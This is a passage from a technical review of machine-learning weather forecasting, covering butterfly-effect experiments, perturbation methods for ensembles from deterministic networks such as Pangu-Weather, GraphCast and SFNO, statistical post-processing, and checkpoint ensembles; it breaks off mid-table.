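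They trained twelve networks on 9 million samples each. Each network had seven hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained to minimise squared error. The data contained either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables, with a time step of 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. Six networks forecast the next state and six estimated the previous one.

When the networks received only the slow variables, differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their starting size, even with a 36-minute step. In networks trained on all or nearly all of the data, smaller differences grew faster. A very small error in the slow variables grows about 80-fold per day in the true equations but 1.8-fold in the networks trained on those variables alone, an eightfold gap in growth rates. The network trained on the full data with the shortest step overshot the true rate, with about a 210-fold increase per day.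 Rates varied considerably between starting states, but not nearly enough to close the gap between 80-fold and 1.8-fold growth.

Backcasting networks, which estimate the previous state, provide separate evidence that coarse data describe a simpler system. A network trained on ERA5 in 24-hour steps forecast usefully for 9.1 days and backcast usefully for 6.5. No physics-based model could do that, because friction and mixing erase small differences as time runs forward, so running the equations backwards rapidly amplifies any small error. Lorenz's equations blew up almost at once when run backwards. A network trained on their slow variables in six-hour steps could still backcast, but one trained on all the variables in 36-minute steps also blew up. Coarse-graining had removed the motions that make the system hard to reverse and through which tiny errors grow.

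To look for the same dependence in a real weather model, the researchers used the four networks of Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours and share the same training archive and loss. Normally the 24-hour network makes most of the forecast and the others fill in the remaining hours. The researchers instead ran each network on its own from one date per month in 2020 and 2021, with 16 members per date.

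The DKE from the smallest perturbations grew faster as the time step shortened. It grew slowly in the 24-hour network, at a rate that did not depend on the perturbation's initial size, but rapidly in the one-hour network, where growth approached that in the physics-based ICON model. In the one-hour network, DKE also grew fastest at small scales and spread to larger ones, as in the atmosphere. But the period of useful skill, measured by the 500 hPa height pattern, fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

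The one-hour network is a flawed example of the butterfly effect, and the researchers call its growth only "butterfly-like". The fastest early growth was not necessarily where it rained. At the smallest scales, the spread eventually exceeded the saturation ceiling of twice the energy in ERA5, which cannot happen with realistic members. The network also became unstable near the poles, so the main comparison covers only latitudes below 60 degrees. Processor noise is a less likely cause of the growth, because the researchers used full single precision and found no divergence when they set the perturbation to zero. At lower precision, the DKE grew noticeably faster.

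### Where the explanations conflict

For each explanation, the table shows whether tiny differences should grow fast if that explanation alone accounted for the muting. It includes networks trained on PlaSim, the simplified climate model, whose output has no analysis error. One of these was a diffusion network, which turns random noise into a forecast through a series of small corrections.

| Experiment | If the loss is the cause | If analysis errors are the cause | If coarse data are the cause | Result |
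|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lorenz variables, squared error | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Slow Lorenz variables only, squared error | Slow | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| PlaSim, diffusion network | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow |

Only the coarse-data explanation fits every row. The Lorenz result shows that squared error does not by itself remove the butterfly effect, and the researchers conclude that averaging is not the main cause. That conclusion is right, but the result is limited because the full set of Lorenz variables determines the next state exactly. Each input has only one possible outcome, so the average is the correct answer. Squared error mutes differences only when the input leaves the outcome uncertain. Removing the fast variables creates that uncertainty, and a network trained with squared error then predicts the average of the possible outcomes. For a deterministic network trained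 on ERA5, coarse data and averaging are therefore parts of the same process.

The PlaSim row is weaker evidence than it looks. To isolate the effect of the perturbed starting state, the researchers gave every member the same random noise, as Selz and Craig did with GenCast. In a probabilistic network, the noise represents everything the coarse input omits. Using the same noise for every member is like assuming they all have identical small-scale weather, so even a perfect probabilistic network should show little fast growth in this test.

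Chen and colleagues started each of four probabilistic models from a single state and let the noise vary between members. At 400 kilometres, the spread in AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast was already close to its ceiling at the first output, so the test cannot show whether spread would grow in these models. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the DKE in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at that scale. Its DKE should have grown rapidly, but it fell for a few hours and then levelled off. NeuralGCM was trained on the CRPS instead of squared error, so that change did not restore the fast growth. But part of its loss ignored wavelengths shorter than about 500 kilometres, and its grid is coarse, so the test does not isolate one cause.

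Networks trained on PlaSim and on the slow Lorenz variables also lacked the effect, so analysis errors are not needed to explain its absence. Analysis errors may still contribute in networks trained on ERA5. The Pangu-Weather results fit both explanations, because a shorter step removes less of the fast motion and also pairs states that share more of their analysis error. Adding realistic errors to the full Lorenz data and retraining the networks would help to separate the two. If fast growth then disappeared, analysis errors alone could be enough to suppress it.

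These results don't weaken the conditional-mean argument as an explanation for ordinary shortfalls in spread. The Lorenz and Pangu-Weather experiments tested how very small differences grow, whereas weather centres start their ensembles from much larger ones. For those larger differences, the relevant factor is how much variance the network discards at each step. ERA5 leaves out enough small-scale detail for the conditional variance to matter. In the SFNO and GraphCast experiments, changing the loss changed the spread.

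A network may average even when its input is complete. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, used a simpler Lorenz system with 40 variables, all included in the input. They trained a deterministic network to forecast the equivalent of five days ahead, then ran both the network and the true equations from perturbed starting states. They scored each ensemble with the CRPS and the variogram score. The CRPS evaluates each variable separately, while the variogram score evaluates the differences between pairs of variables, so it detects members that have the right values in the wrong combinations.

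Howard and Barnes then divided the skill on the variogram score by the skill on the CRPS. When they set the size of the starting perturbations so that the spread matched that of a diffusion model, the ratio was 0.91 for the true equations and 0.75 for the diffusion model. For the deterministic network, it was between 0.42 and 0.58 across the two perturbation sizes they tried. A developer could therefore enlarge the perturbations until the network had the right amount of spread and still get ensemble members with unrealistic relations between places. Howard and Barnes attribute this to the deterministic network collapsing the ensemble's diversity. A likely reason is that the five-day map is too complicated for the network to fit exactly, so training on squared error makes it average over the details it cannot fit, much as it averages over details missing from the data.

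### Does realistic error growth have to cost skill?

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* treats coarse-graining as a major reason learned models forecast so well. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth that those motions cause. In physics-based models, each refinement of the grid improves large-scale accuracy less, partly because the newly resolved motions amplify errors quickly. Many weather models already leave out some physics on purpose by filtering sound waves from their equations, but sound waves hardly affect the weather, whereas thunderstorms and other small-scale motions do.

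The two goals conflicted in the networks tested, but the experiments don't show that the conflict is unavoidable. In the Lorenz experiments, the network trained on the full data had forecast errors about seven times as large as those of the network trained on the slow variables with a six-hour step. The forecasts started from exact states, from which the true equations would have made almost no error, so the difference must come from the network's own mistakes. With a 36-minute step, the full-data network's error in the slow variables was already about seven times that of the slow-variable network after a single step. Some of the lost skill probably came from the harder learning task, because the full-data network had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8 with the same width and depth. Adding information to the input cannot make the best possible forecast of the slow variables worse.

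The one-hour Pangu-Weather network has a similar problem. It runs 24 times for each day of the forecast, and each run adds errors that the next one amplifies. Instability and these accumulated errors explain most of the lost skill better than the butterfly effect does. Physics-based models have the butterfly effect and still make useful forecasts for more than a week. When initial errors are as large as they are today, the effect adds little to forecast error on most days, so a network that reproduced it accurately should not lose seven days of skill.

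Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure skill. A smooth single forecast has a lower RMSE than a realistic one, so a network can seem to lose skill just by becoming more realistic. In an ensemble, averaging the members smooths the forecast, so a network can become more realistic without making the ensemble mean less accurate.

Many outcomes can follow from the same coarse input, but a deterministic network trained on coarse data can predict only one of them, so some trade-off is unavoidable. Predicting the average gives the lowest squared error but too little variance. A sharp, realistic prediction has a higher error, and the network still gives the same prediction every time it runs on that input.

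Better training data could remove part of that uncertainty, but Selz and Craig doubt that a finer reanalysis would be enough, since its errors would still be large compared with the tiny differences behind the butterfly effect. Training on one long, high-resolution simulation would avoid analysis errors, because the simulated state is known exactly. They think this would probably take too much computing, and the network would also learn the simulation's faults. They also suggest training a probabilistic network on ensembles that start from tiny perturbations, but such a network would work only for the perturbation size in its training data.

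*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* suggests another approach, based on the Mori–Zwanzig formalism from statistical physics. When one removes the fast variables from a set of equations, their influence on the remaining variables reappears as a dependence on past states and a term that acts like random forcing. A deterministic network can take in past states, but it has no random term, so it cannot represent that part of the missing variance. The paper proposes representing the lost motions through memory and noise, but it does not show that a network built this way would recover the butterfly effect without losing skill.

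## Running a deterministic model from perturbed starting states

The obvious way to get an ensemble from a deterministic network is to run it from many slightly different starting states. The runs are cheap. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, report that their network forecasts one day ahead in 1.4 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 50 members out to ten days would take about 12 minutes. The hard part is choosing the differences. If $Y$ is the best available starting state and $g_h$ is the network's forecast $h$ steps ahead, member $m$ of the ensemble is

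$$x_h^m = g_h(Y + \delta^m)$$

and the methods differ only in the perturbation $\delta^m$.

### Four kinds of perturbation

The simplest perturbation is independent Gaussian noise, a separate random number for every variable at every grid point:

$$\delta = \gamma\,\sigma\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variable's standard deviation and $\gamma$ sets the amplitude. *FourCastNet* (2022) describes a 100-member ensemble made this way. The ensemble mean was more accurate than the unperturbed forecast at longer range but slightly less accurate in the first 48 hours. The paper attributes the early loss to averaging, which probably blurs fine details. If noise averages to zero and grows linearly, the mean of many members equals the unperturbed forecast. A worse mean therefore also suggests that the noise was too large for the network to respond linearly.

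FourCastNet's developers used a noise amplitude of 0.3 standard deviations. Bülte and colleagues followed their recipe with Pangu-Weather and found in early experiments that 0.001 worked better. Near-surface temperature has a global standard deviation of about 20 °C, so the noise at each grid point is 6 °C for FourCastNet and 0.02 °C for Pangu-Weather. Both networks start from ERA5, so the two amplitudes would be similar if the noise represented uncertainty about the starting state. They differ 300-fold, and neither is close to a realistic analysis error of up to about 1 °C. The amplitude is therefore a setting that developers tune for each network, and it does not measure uncertainty about the starting state.

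An amplitude of 0.001 is close to no noise. Winkler and Denhard found that random noise in Pangu-Weather takes about four days to regain its original size. If the differences then doubled daily, noise of 0.02 °C would grow to only about 0.3 °C by the end of Bülte and colleagues' forecasts, which lasted just under eight days. The typical error by then was around 1.5 °C. Larger noise would leave more spread, but it evidently reduced Pangu-Weather's accuracy by more than the added spread could make up for.

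Smooth noise is more likely to persist in the forecast, because neighbouring points receive similar values. Bi and colleagues used Perlin noise, which sets random slopes on a coarse lattice and interpolates between them. They made 99 noise fields $P_s$ and started Pangu-Weather from $Y + 0.2P_s$, plus one run without noise. The ensemble mean was slightly worse than the single forecast at one day and clearly better beyond five days. At seven days, it reduced the RMSE of 500 hPa height by 10 per cent, from 51 to 46 metres, and that of the east-west wind near the surface by 15 per cent, from 3.48 to 2.96 metres per second. Bi and colleagues scored only the mean in this experiment, and averaging lowers the RMSE whether or not the members spread by the right amount.

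Google DeepMind's researchers added smooth Gaussian noise to GraphCast's starting states to make an ensemble they could compare with their own probabilistic model, as *GenCast* describes. They perturbed temperature, wind and the height of the pressure surfaces, scaling the noise to 0.085 times each variable's typical change over six hours. A temperature that typically changes by 2 °C in that time would get noise of about 0.17 °C. The noise stays similar over distances of around 1,200 kilometres. They chose this amplitude and distance by comparing the CRPS of forecasts made with six amplitudes and four distances, from 30 to 3,000 kilometres. GraphCast takes two consecutive states as input, and the researchers added the same noise to both. The network would probably have treated any difference in noise between them as real change over six hours. Unlike ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations,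 this method can produce any number of starting states.

Random field perturbations use real weather in place of synthetic noise. Magnusson and colleagues proposed them in 2009 for physics-based ensembles. The method takes two past states from the same month in different years, subtracts one from the other and scales the result:

$$\delta = \alpha\,\frac{Y_{\tau_1} - Y_{\tau_2}}{\|Y_{\tau_1} - Y_{\tau_2}\|}$$

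The denominator is the total energy of the difference, so every perturbation has the same overall size, which $\alpha$ sets. Using the difference between two states keeps the perturbation nearly balanced outside the tropics, where the wind and the slope of the pressure surfaces nearly satisfy a linear relation, $LY = 0$. If two states satisfy it, so does any multiple of their difference, because $L(Y_{\tau_1} - Y_{\tau_2}) = 0 - 0$. Independent noise breaks the relation at every grid point. However, the difference between, say, July 2019 and July 2021 is unrelated to today's weather, so the perturbation is no larger than usual around a developing storm.

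The last method uses the starting states of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, so $\delta^m = Z^m - Y$, where $Z^m$ is the starting state of ECMWF's member $m$. It is the only one of the four methods whose perturbations depend on the day's observations and on where the flow is unstable. It was the worst method in the first systematic comparison, although this dependence should have made it the best.

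### Pangu-Weather over Europe

Bülte and colleagues posted that comparison in March 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* published it in March 2026. The numbers here come from the 2024 version. The team ran Pangu-Weather once a day at 00 UTC out to 186 hours, with 50 members for each method. They perturbed the global state but scored only five variables over Europe, against ERA5 for the whole of 2022. The benchmark was ECMWF's 50-member ensemble without statistical correction. They also tested two statistical methods, EasyUQ and a distributional regression network, which start from a single unperturbed Pangu-Weather forecast.

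The table gives the average CRPS for two of the variables. Lower is better, and the heights are converted from geopotential to metres.

| Variable and range | ECMWF ensemble | Gaussian noise | ECMWF starts | Random fields | EasyUQ | Regression network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-surface temperature (°C), 6–48 h | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 48–120 h | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
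| 120 h and beyond | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 500 hPa height (m), 6–48 h | 3.4 | 4.9 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 48–120 h | 12.3 | 17.8 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| 120 h and beyond | 29.7 | 43.7 | 48.2 | 30.6 | 34.3 | 33.1 |

The Gaussian ensemble's fifty runs, perturbed with an amplitude of 0.001, were nearly identical, so the ensemble scored about as well as one would expect from a single forecast. If the errors are normally distributed, a forecast with no spread has an expected CRPS 41 per cent worse than one with the correct spread. The Gaussian ensemble's scores in the table are 32 to 50 per cent worse than those of the regression network, which used the same forecasts.

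Random fields did far better. Their scores were within about 10 per cent of those of ECMWF's ensemble in every row except short-range temperature, where they were better than ECMWF's. They still had too little spread. In all three perturbed ensembles, the standard deviation of the temperature forecasts was clearly below the error of the ensemble mean. Bülte and colleagues' PIT histograms, computed at ten randomly chosen grid points, also showed clear underdispersion for near-surface wind and temperature. Random fields were better calibrated for 500 hPa height.

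A good CRPS is compatible with a poor spread, because the score punishes moderate errors in spread only lightly. If the ensemble mean is unbiased, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the members have a spread of $r$, the expected score for bell-shaped distributions is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{1+r^2} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

At $r = 1$ this gives 0.56, and at $r = 0.5$ it gives 0.61, only 8 per cent worse. An ensemble with half the spread it needs can therefore score almost as well as a reliable one, although it would badly understate the chance of a rare event.

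Surprisingly, the ensemble that started from ECMWF's states lost spread during the first 24 hours. ECMWF includes singular vectors in those states because they grow fast, and the spread does grow in its own model, but the same perturbations need not grow fast in Pangu-Weather. Bülte and colleagues suggest that scale also matters, since the random fields are larger in scale than ECMWF's perturbations and grew faster at first. This is consistent with deterministic training, which damps small-scale differences more than large-scale ones. Selz and Craig's pilot study had found a similar loss of spread on the first day.

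This shrinkage does not explain the very poor scores, such as 17.4 metres for 500 hPa height in the first two days, because the Gaussian ensemble scored 4.9 with almost no spread. The likely cause is a systematic difference between ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5, which arises partly because their grids represent mountains differently. Every member started with that bias, and the study scored every forecast against ERA5. Adding only each ECMWF member's difference from the ensemble mean to the ERA5 state could remove most of the bias, but the study did not test this. The study is good evidence that Pangu-Weather damps ECMWF's perturbations at first, but weak evidence that differences between past weather maps make better perturbations than those from an assimilation system.

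Forecasts were notably worse with FourCastNet than with Pangu-Weather, and beat ECMWF's ensemble only for near-surface temperature in about the first 50 hours. Beyond 120 hours, the random-field ensemble scored 44 metres for 500 hPa height, against 31 with Pangu-Weather. The three perturbation methods were also much closer to each other, at 44, 45 and 49 metres. In the first 48 hours, ECMWF's starting states gave the best (lowest) height score of the three and random fields gave the worst. The ranking of perturbation methods may therefore differ between networks.

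### Adding uncertainty to a finished forecast

EasyUQ and the distributional regression network estimate forecast uncertainty from past errors. Both need an archive of single forecasts and of the weather that followed, here from 2018 to 2021, but only one run of the weather model per forecast.

EasyUQ treats each grid point and lead time separately. It makes one assumption: when the forecast is higher, the distribution of outcomes shifts upwards or stays put. Among all sets of distributions that satisfy this, it picks the one with the lowest CRPS on the archive. Sort the $T$ past forecasts from lowest to highest and let $Y_i$ be the outcome that followed forecast $i$. The probability of an outcome no higher than $y$, given forecast $t$, is then

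$$\hat F_t(y) = \min_{k \le t}\;\max_{\ell \ge t}\;\frac{1}{\ell - k + 1}\sum_{i=k}^{\ell} \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \le y\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. In practice the formula pools neighbouring cases whenever they contradict the assumption. Suppose the archive holds five cases, and the user wants the chance that the temperature is 12 °C or less.

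| Past forecast (°C) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (°C) | 9 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 12 °C or less? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EasyUQ probability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The probability should fall as the forecast rises, but the cases at 11 and 12 °C are in the wrong order, so EasyUQ averages them. Repeating this for every value of $y$ gives a full distribution. The real archive has around 1,460 cases per grid point, and the method needs no tuning.

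The distributional regression network uses more information. Its inputs are Pangu-Weather's forecasts of several variables at the same level and five learned numbers that represent the location. A single hidden layer of 512 units turns these into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Bülte and colleagues trained one network for each variable and lead time, on all European grid points together, to minimise the CRPS. The method was only slightly better than EasyUQ. They suspect that the network had too few inputs, since earlier versions of the method gained a lot from additional variables.

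These two methods gave the best forecasts at short range and the best calibration overall, sometimes better than ECMWF's ensemble. They can correct biases, which a perturbed start cannot, and they include every source of error that shows up in the archive, whether from the starting state or the network. In *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2026), Biegert, Koster and Lerch found a similar pattern over a wider range of models and variables. They report that statistically corrected forecasts can beat ECMWF's ensemble for up to a week for selected variables, though the results depend on the model and the correction method.

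Part of this advantage comes from the benchmark. Bülte and colleagues fitted their statistical methods to ERA5 and scored them against ERA5, but they did not correct the ECMWF ensemble in the same way because downloading enough old forecasts to fit a correction took too long. They mention a 2023 comparison at Norwegian weather stations in which Pangu-Weather and physics-based forecasts were of very similar quality after the same kind of correction. The gains in near-surface temperature were largest over mountains, where one would expect a mismatch between two models' terrain to matter most.

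Beyond 120 hours, the random-field ensemble overtook both statistical methods. This is probably because those methods can only put a distribution around one forecast, which by then may have the wrong storm track, whereas an ensemble contains several tracks and averages over them. EasyUQ also gives the same distribution whenever the forecast value at a place is the same. A forecast of 20 °C under a settled high gets the same uncertainty as one with a front nearby, so the method can be reliable on average without showing which days are more uncertain. The regression network could in principle separate the two cases if its other input variables differ between them.

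Both methods give a separate distribution at each grid point, with no information about which values occur together at different points, so neither produces weather maps. Values drawn independently at each point would form the same kind of patchwork as a shuffled ensemble.

Ensemble copula coupling fixes this by using the rank order of another ensemble's members. At each point, the user takes 50 values from the corrected distribution and assigns them according to the ranks of the other ensemble's 50 members. If member 7 of ECMWF's ensemble is the third warmest at a point, it receives the third-warmest corrected value, so the maps keep the spatial patterns of ECMWF's members. The Schaake shuffle instead uses the ranks of observations from past dates, which avoids the need for a second ensemble but loses the link to the current weather. The best-known source of ranks for ensemble copula coupling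 is a physics-based ensemble, so a centre using it would still have to run that ensemble, even if the aim was to replace it.

### Three networks and four perturbations

Both the perturbation method and the choice of network affected the results over Europe, but two networks are too few to separate their effects. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They posted the study in November 2025, and their May 2026 revision reversed one of its main conclusions.

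The networks were GraphCast, SFNO and FuXi, which uses separate weights for the first five days and the next five. In the revised version, the researchers combined each network with four perturbations: smooth Gaussian noise, Perlin noise and two kinds of bred vector, a perturbation that the network itself has amplified in short trial runs. The resulting 12 ensembles of 50 members each started from ERA5 in August 2022 and ran for ten days on a one-degree grid. The researchers compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its probabilistic learned ensemble, AIFS ENS.

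Almeida and colleagues scored forecasts of the catastrophic floods in Pakistan and the record heatwave in southern China in August 2022, looking at daily rainfall and maximum temperature above the 99th percentile for 1990–2020. They used the ROC skill score, which measures how well forecast probabilities separate days and places where the event happens from those where it doesn't. If one case of each kind is picked at random, and $A$ is the chance that the forecast gave the higher probability to the real event, the score is $2A - 1$, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because only the order of the probabilities matters, halving them all leaves the score unchanged. A high score therefore shows that an ensemble can distinguish extreme events from other cases, but not that its spread is right.

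In the first version of the study, the stronger kind of bred vector gave the highest scores for both events, while Gaussian noise produced almost no spread in three-day forecasts of rainfall over Pakistan with any of the networks. In some cases, though, scores differed more between networks than between perturbations. For Pakistan's rainfall one day ahead, GraphCast scored 0.83 with the stronger bred vectors and 0.76 with Gaussian noise, while SFNO stayed below 0.34 with every perturbation. SFNO does not forecast rain itself, and the separate network that derives rain from its output was trained on ERA5 rather than on SFNO forecasts. The order of the networks changed for China's heat, where SFNO with the stronger bred vectors scored 0.93 at one day, close to the 0.95 of AIFS ENS.

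In the revision, Almeida and colleagues chose the size of each perturbation by testing a range of amplitudes, looking for a low CRPS, a low error of the ensemble mean and a spread comparable to that error. Simple smooth noise now matched or slightly beat the bred vectors on global scores. It also took less computation, since each bred-vector member needs four times as many network runs as a noise member. They conclude that the noise has to be smooth and the right size but need not follow the day's weather. They suggest that smooth noise lines up with the network's growing patterns within the first step, whereas independent noise takes several steps.

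This also explains an apparent conflict with the results over Europe, because "Gaussian noise" meant a separate random number at each grid point in one study and a smooth random field in the other. The GraphCast tuning in *GenCast* also favoured smooth noise, with a correlation distance of 1,200 kilometres chosen from a range that included 30 kilometres, about one cell of a quarter-degree grid.

To find out how much each choice mattered, Almeida and colleagues split the variation among the 12 ensembles into parts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be a quantity such as spread or CRPS for perturbation $i$ and network $j$, with $p = 4$ perturbations and $m = 3$ networks. The part due to the perturbation is

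$$SS_{\text{pert}} = m\sum_{i}\left(\bar Y_{i\cdot} - \bar Y_{\cdot\cdot}\right)^2$$

where $\bar Y_{i\cdot}$ is the average over networks for one perturbation and $\bar Y_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the average over everything. The part due to the network has the same form with the roles exchanged. Dividing each by the total variation gives its share. Whatever remains is interaction, meaning that some perturbations suit some networks better than others.

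Suppose, as a made-up example, that network A has a spread of 1.0 with one perturbation and 1.4 with another, and network B has 1.2 and 1.6 with the same two. The total sum of squares is 0.20, of which 0.16 (80 per cent) comes from the perturbation and 0.04 (20 per cent) from the network, with no interaction between them.

The real calculation, done at every grid point and lead time, showed that the choice of perturbation affected the spread most early in the forecast and less later. Beyond day five, the choice of network dominated. Skill depended mainly on the network and secondarily on the perturbation. The result for spread is physically reasonable because, after a few days, most of the surviving difference between members lies in patterns that the network amplifies, whatever the perturbation's initial shape. The network's growth rate therefore determines how far the members separate.

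These shares may not hold generally, though. The researchers chose the best size for every perturbation by the same criteria, which removed much of the difference between methods before the comparison. Including a network with a weak rainfall component increases the share due to the network. The researchers also tuned on forecasts from 15 August 2022, inside the month they tested, and one month on a coarse grid contains few independent weather situations.

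### How much perturbed starts can achieve

A deterministic network makes a useful ensemble with suitable smooth perturbations to its starting state. FuXi and GraphCast ensembles made this way matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on global CRPS for temperature up to three to five days ahead, and Pangu-Weather perturbed with random fields came close to it over Europe for a week. Skill declined faster for rainfall. Over Pakistan, the perturbed ensembles generally had too little spread around the heaviest rain, where ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS both showed large uncertainty.

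Tuning the amplitude can correct the spread at one lead time but not at all of them. Selz and Craig's pilot study found a 27 per cent shortfall in Pangu-Weather's wind spread at day three. The starting perturbations would have to be 38 per cent larger to make this up, if they still grew linearly. The ensemble would then start with 38 per cent too much spread, and its members would be less accurate on the first day than they needed to be. The early losses in the FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather ensembles seem to result from this compromise. *GenCast*'s amplitude for GraphCast is necessarily a compromise, because it was chosen for the best CRPS over a range of lead times.

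The larger starting perturbations also have to compensate for model uncertainty, which perturbing the start doesn't represent. They can raise the total spread to the right level, but not necessarily in the right places or on the right days, and in Howard and Barnes's test the extra spread came with unrealistic relationships between places. Neither the European study nor the August 2022 study grouped forecasts by their spread, so nobody has shown with these ensembles that forecasts with more spread are more likely to be wrong.

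In tests by Almeida and colleagues, AIFS ENS gave the best skill for the computing used, on every variable and at every ensemble size. It needs 38 gigabytes of graphics memory by default. They recommend perturbed deterministic networks mainly for short-range forecasts at centres that lack this much memory or have no probabilistic model available. At short range, 30 members of FuXi or GraphCast with smooth noise approached the skill of AIFS ENS for near-surface temperature and used far less memory.

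Bülte and colleagues suggest adding small perturbations throughout the forecast as well as at the start, for example scaled-down differences between past analyses. This would add randomness at every step without retraining the deterministic network, but the size of the perturbations would also need tuning.

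## Using several trained networks as an ensemble

Perturbing one network's starting state leaves out model uncertainty, which ECMWF represents with random changes to its model's physics. A learned model has no physics formulas to vary, but developers can train the same network several times and use each trained copy, or checkpoint, for some of the ensemble members.

### Why trained copies differ

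A large network can fit the archive about equally well in many ways, so copies that start training from different random weights finish with different weights and make slightly different forecasts from the same starting state. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, write the forecast as an average over all the networks that the training archive $D$ could have produced:

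$$p(x_t \mid x_0, D) = \int p(x_t \mid x_0, N)\, p(N \mid D)\, dN$$

The factor $p(N \mid D)$ describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and an imperfect training method. Independently trained copies of the network are rough samples from this distribution. The factor $p(x_t \mid x_0, N)$ describes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains for a given network $N$.

An ensemble of deterministic copies leaves out the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. In the earlier example, the starting states led to 10 °C half the time and 20 °C the other half. Copies trained on squared error might forecast between 14.5 and 15.5 °C, while the real outcome is always about 5 °C away. More training data would shrink the spread further, because every copy would get closer to 15 °C.

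Small differences between copies grow during a forecast, so copies that nearly agree after six hours can disagree widely after a week. But deterministic training does nothing to make that disagreement match the forecast error, so developers have to check whether the two match.

The copies also need to differ enough to produce adequate spread. SWAG takes less computation than retraining. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to one network's weights from late in training and draws new sets of weights from it. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) tested this on a GraphCast-type network. The spread-skill ratios for 500 hPa height were 0.07 and 0.12 at the two lead times reported, so the ensemble had about a tenth of the spread it needed.

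### Twenty-nine checkpoints and their bred vectors

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, present SFNO-BVMC, a system that combines the SFNO network with bred vectors and multiple checkpoints. They trained the network from scratch for each checkpoint. They also considered saving several checkpoints from each training run, which takes less computation, but they would have had to decide when the copies of the network should separate and how long to train each one afterwards.

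They designed the network to keep as much spread as possible. Of three sizes tested, they chose the largest, with 1.1 billion weights, because its lagged ensembles had the best ratio of spread to error. They trained it only on single six-hour steps, since training on longer rollouts tends to smooth the forecasts. Training each copy took 16 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 4,100 GPU-hours.

The team trained 34 copies of the network and measured the spread of five-day forecasts in random sets of different sizes. The spread levelled off at about 29 copies, so they used 29. That plateau applies only to networks of this design trained on the same data, and it does not show how much spread a different kind of network would add.

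Bred vectors supply the initial-condition uncertainty. Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay developed them in the early 1990s for the American ensemble. The method uses the forecast model itself to find perturbations that grow in the current weather. Mahesh and colleagues compute them separately for each checkpoint:

1. Take the ERA5 state from 12 hours before the forecast starts and add smooth random noise to the 500 hPa height. The noise stays similar over about 500 kilometres.
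2. Run the network for one six-hour step from this perturbed state and again from the unperturbed state.
3. Subtract the unperturbed forecast from the perturbed one. The difference now covers all 74 variables, because the network has adjusted the wind, temperature and humidity to the change in height.
4. Rescale the difference to a fixed size for each variable, separately in the two hemispheres, with a gradual transition across the tropics.
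5. Add the result to the ERA5 state six hours later and repeat steps 2 to 4. Then do the same once more from the starting time of the forecast.

The last rescaled difference is the bred vector. Adding it to the starting state gives one member, and subtracting it gives another. Each round is

$$\delta_{k+1} = a\,\frac{N(x_k + \delta_k) - N(x_k)}{\|N(x_k + \delta_k) - N(x_k)\|}$$

where $x_k$ is the ERA5 state and $a$ is the target size. Breeding therefore repeatedly multiplies the perturbation by the network's derivative matrix and resets its length. In the toy map with 99 shrinking directions and one growing direction, three rounds raise the growing direction's share of the squared length from 1 per cent to more than 99. Real networks separate the directions far less cleanly. Bred vectors contain whatever has grown over the past few steps, whereas ECMWF's singular vectors are the perturbations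 that will grow most over the next two days.

Mahesh and colleagues set $a$ to 0.35 times the network's typical error at 48 hours, which gives perturbations of about 0.4 °C in near-surface temperature and 0.5 metres per second in near-surface wind. They tuned the factor 0.35 on forecasts for 2018. The method needs no data from a weather centre's ensemble, and it can supply any number of perturbations.

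The exact method of generating perturbations may not matter much. After finishing the analysis, the team found that their code had used the wrong position of the sun in the first two rounds of breeding. Correcting this left the scores almost unchanged. Almeida and colleagues also found that well-tuned smooth noise did as well as bred vectors in other networks.

### What each part adds

To separate the two sources of spread, Mahesh and colleagues ran three ensembles from 52 dates in 2018, one per week.

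| Ensemble | Members | Ratio of spread to error |
|---|---|---|
| 29 checkpoints, unperturbed start | 29 | Too low early in the forecast |
| 1 checkpoint, 29 bred vectors added and subtracted | 58 | Too low at 3 to 5 days |
| 29 checkpoints, 1 bred vector each, added and subtracted | 58 | Approaches 1 at longer range |

One would expect this pattern if starting errors and model errors both contribute. Suppose differences grow by a factor of 1.5 per day, the starting state has an error variance of 1, and the model adds an independent error with variance 0.5 each day. The table shows how much of the correct spread an ensemble would have if it represented only one source of error.

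| Day | Starting errors only | Model errors only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

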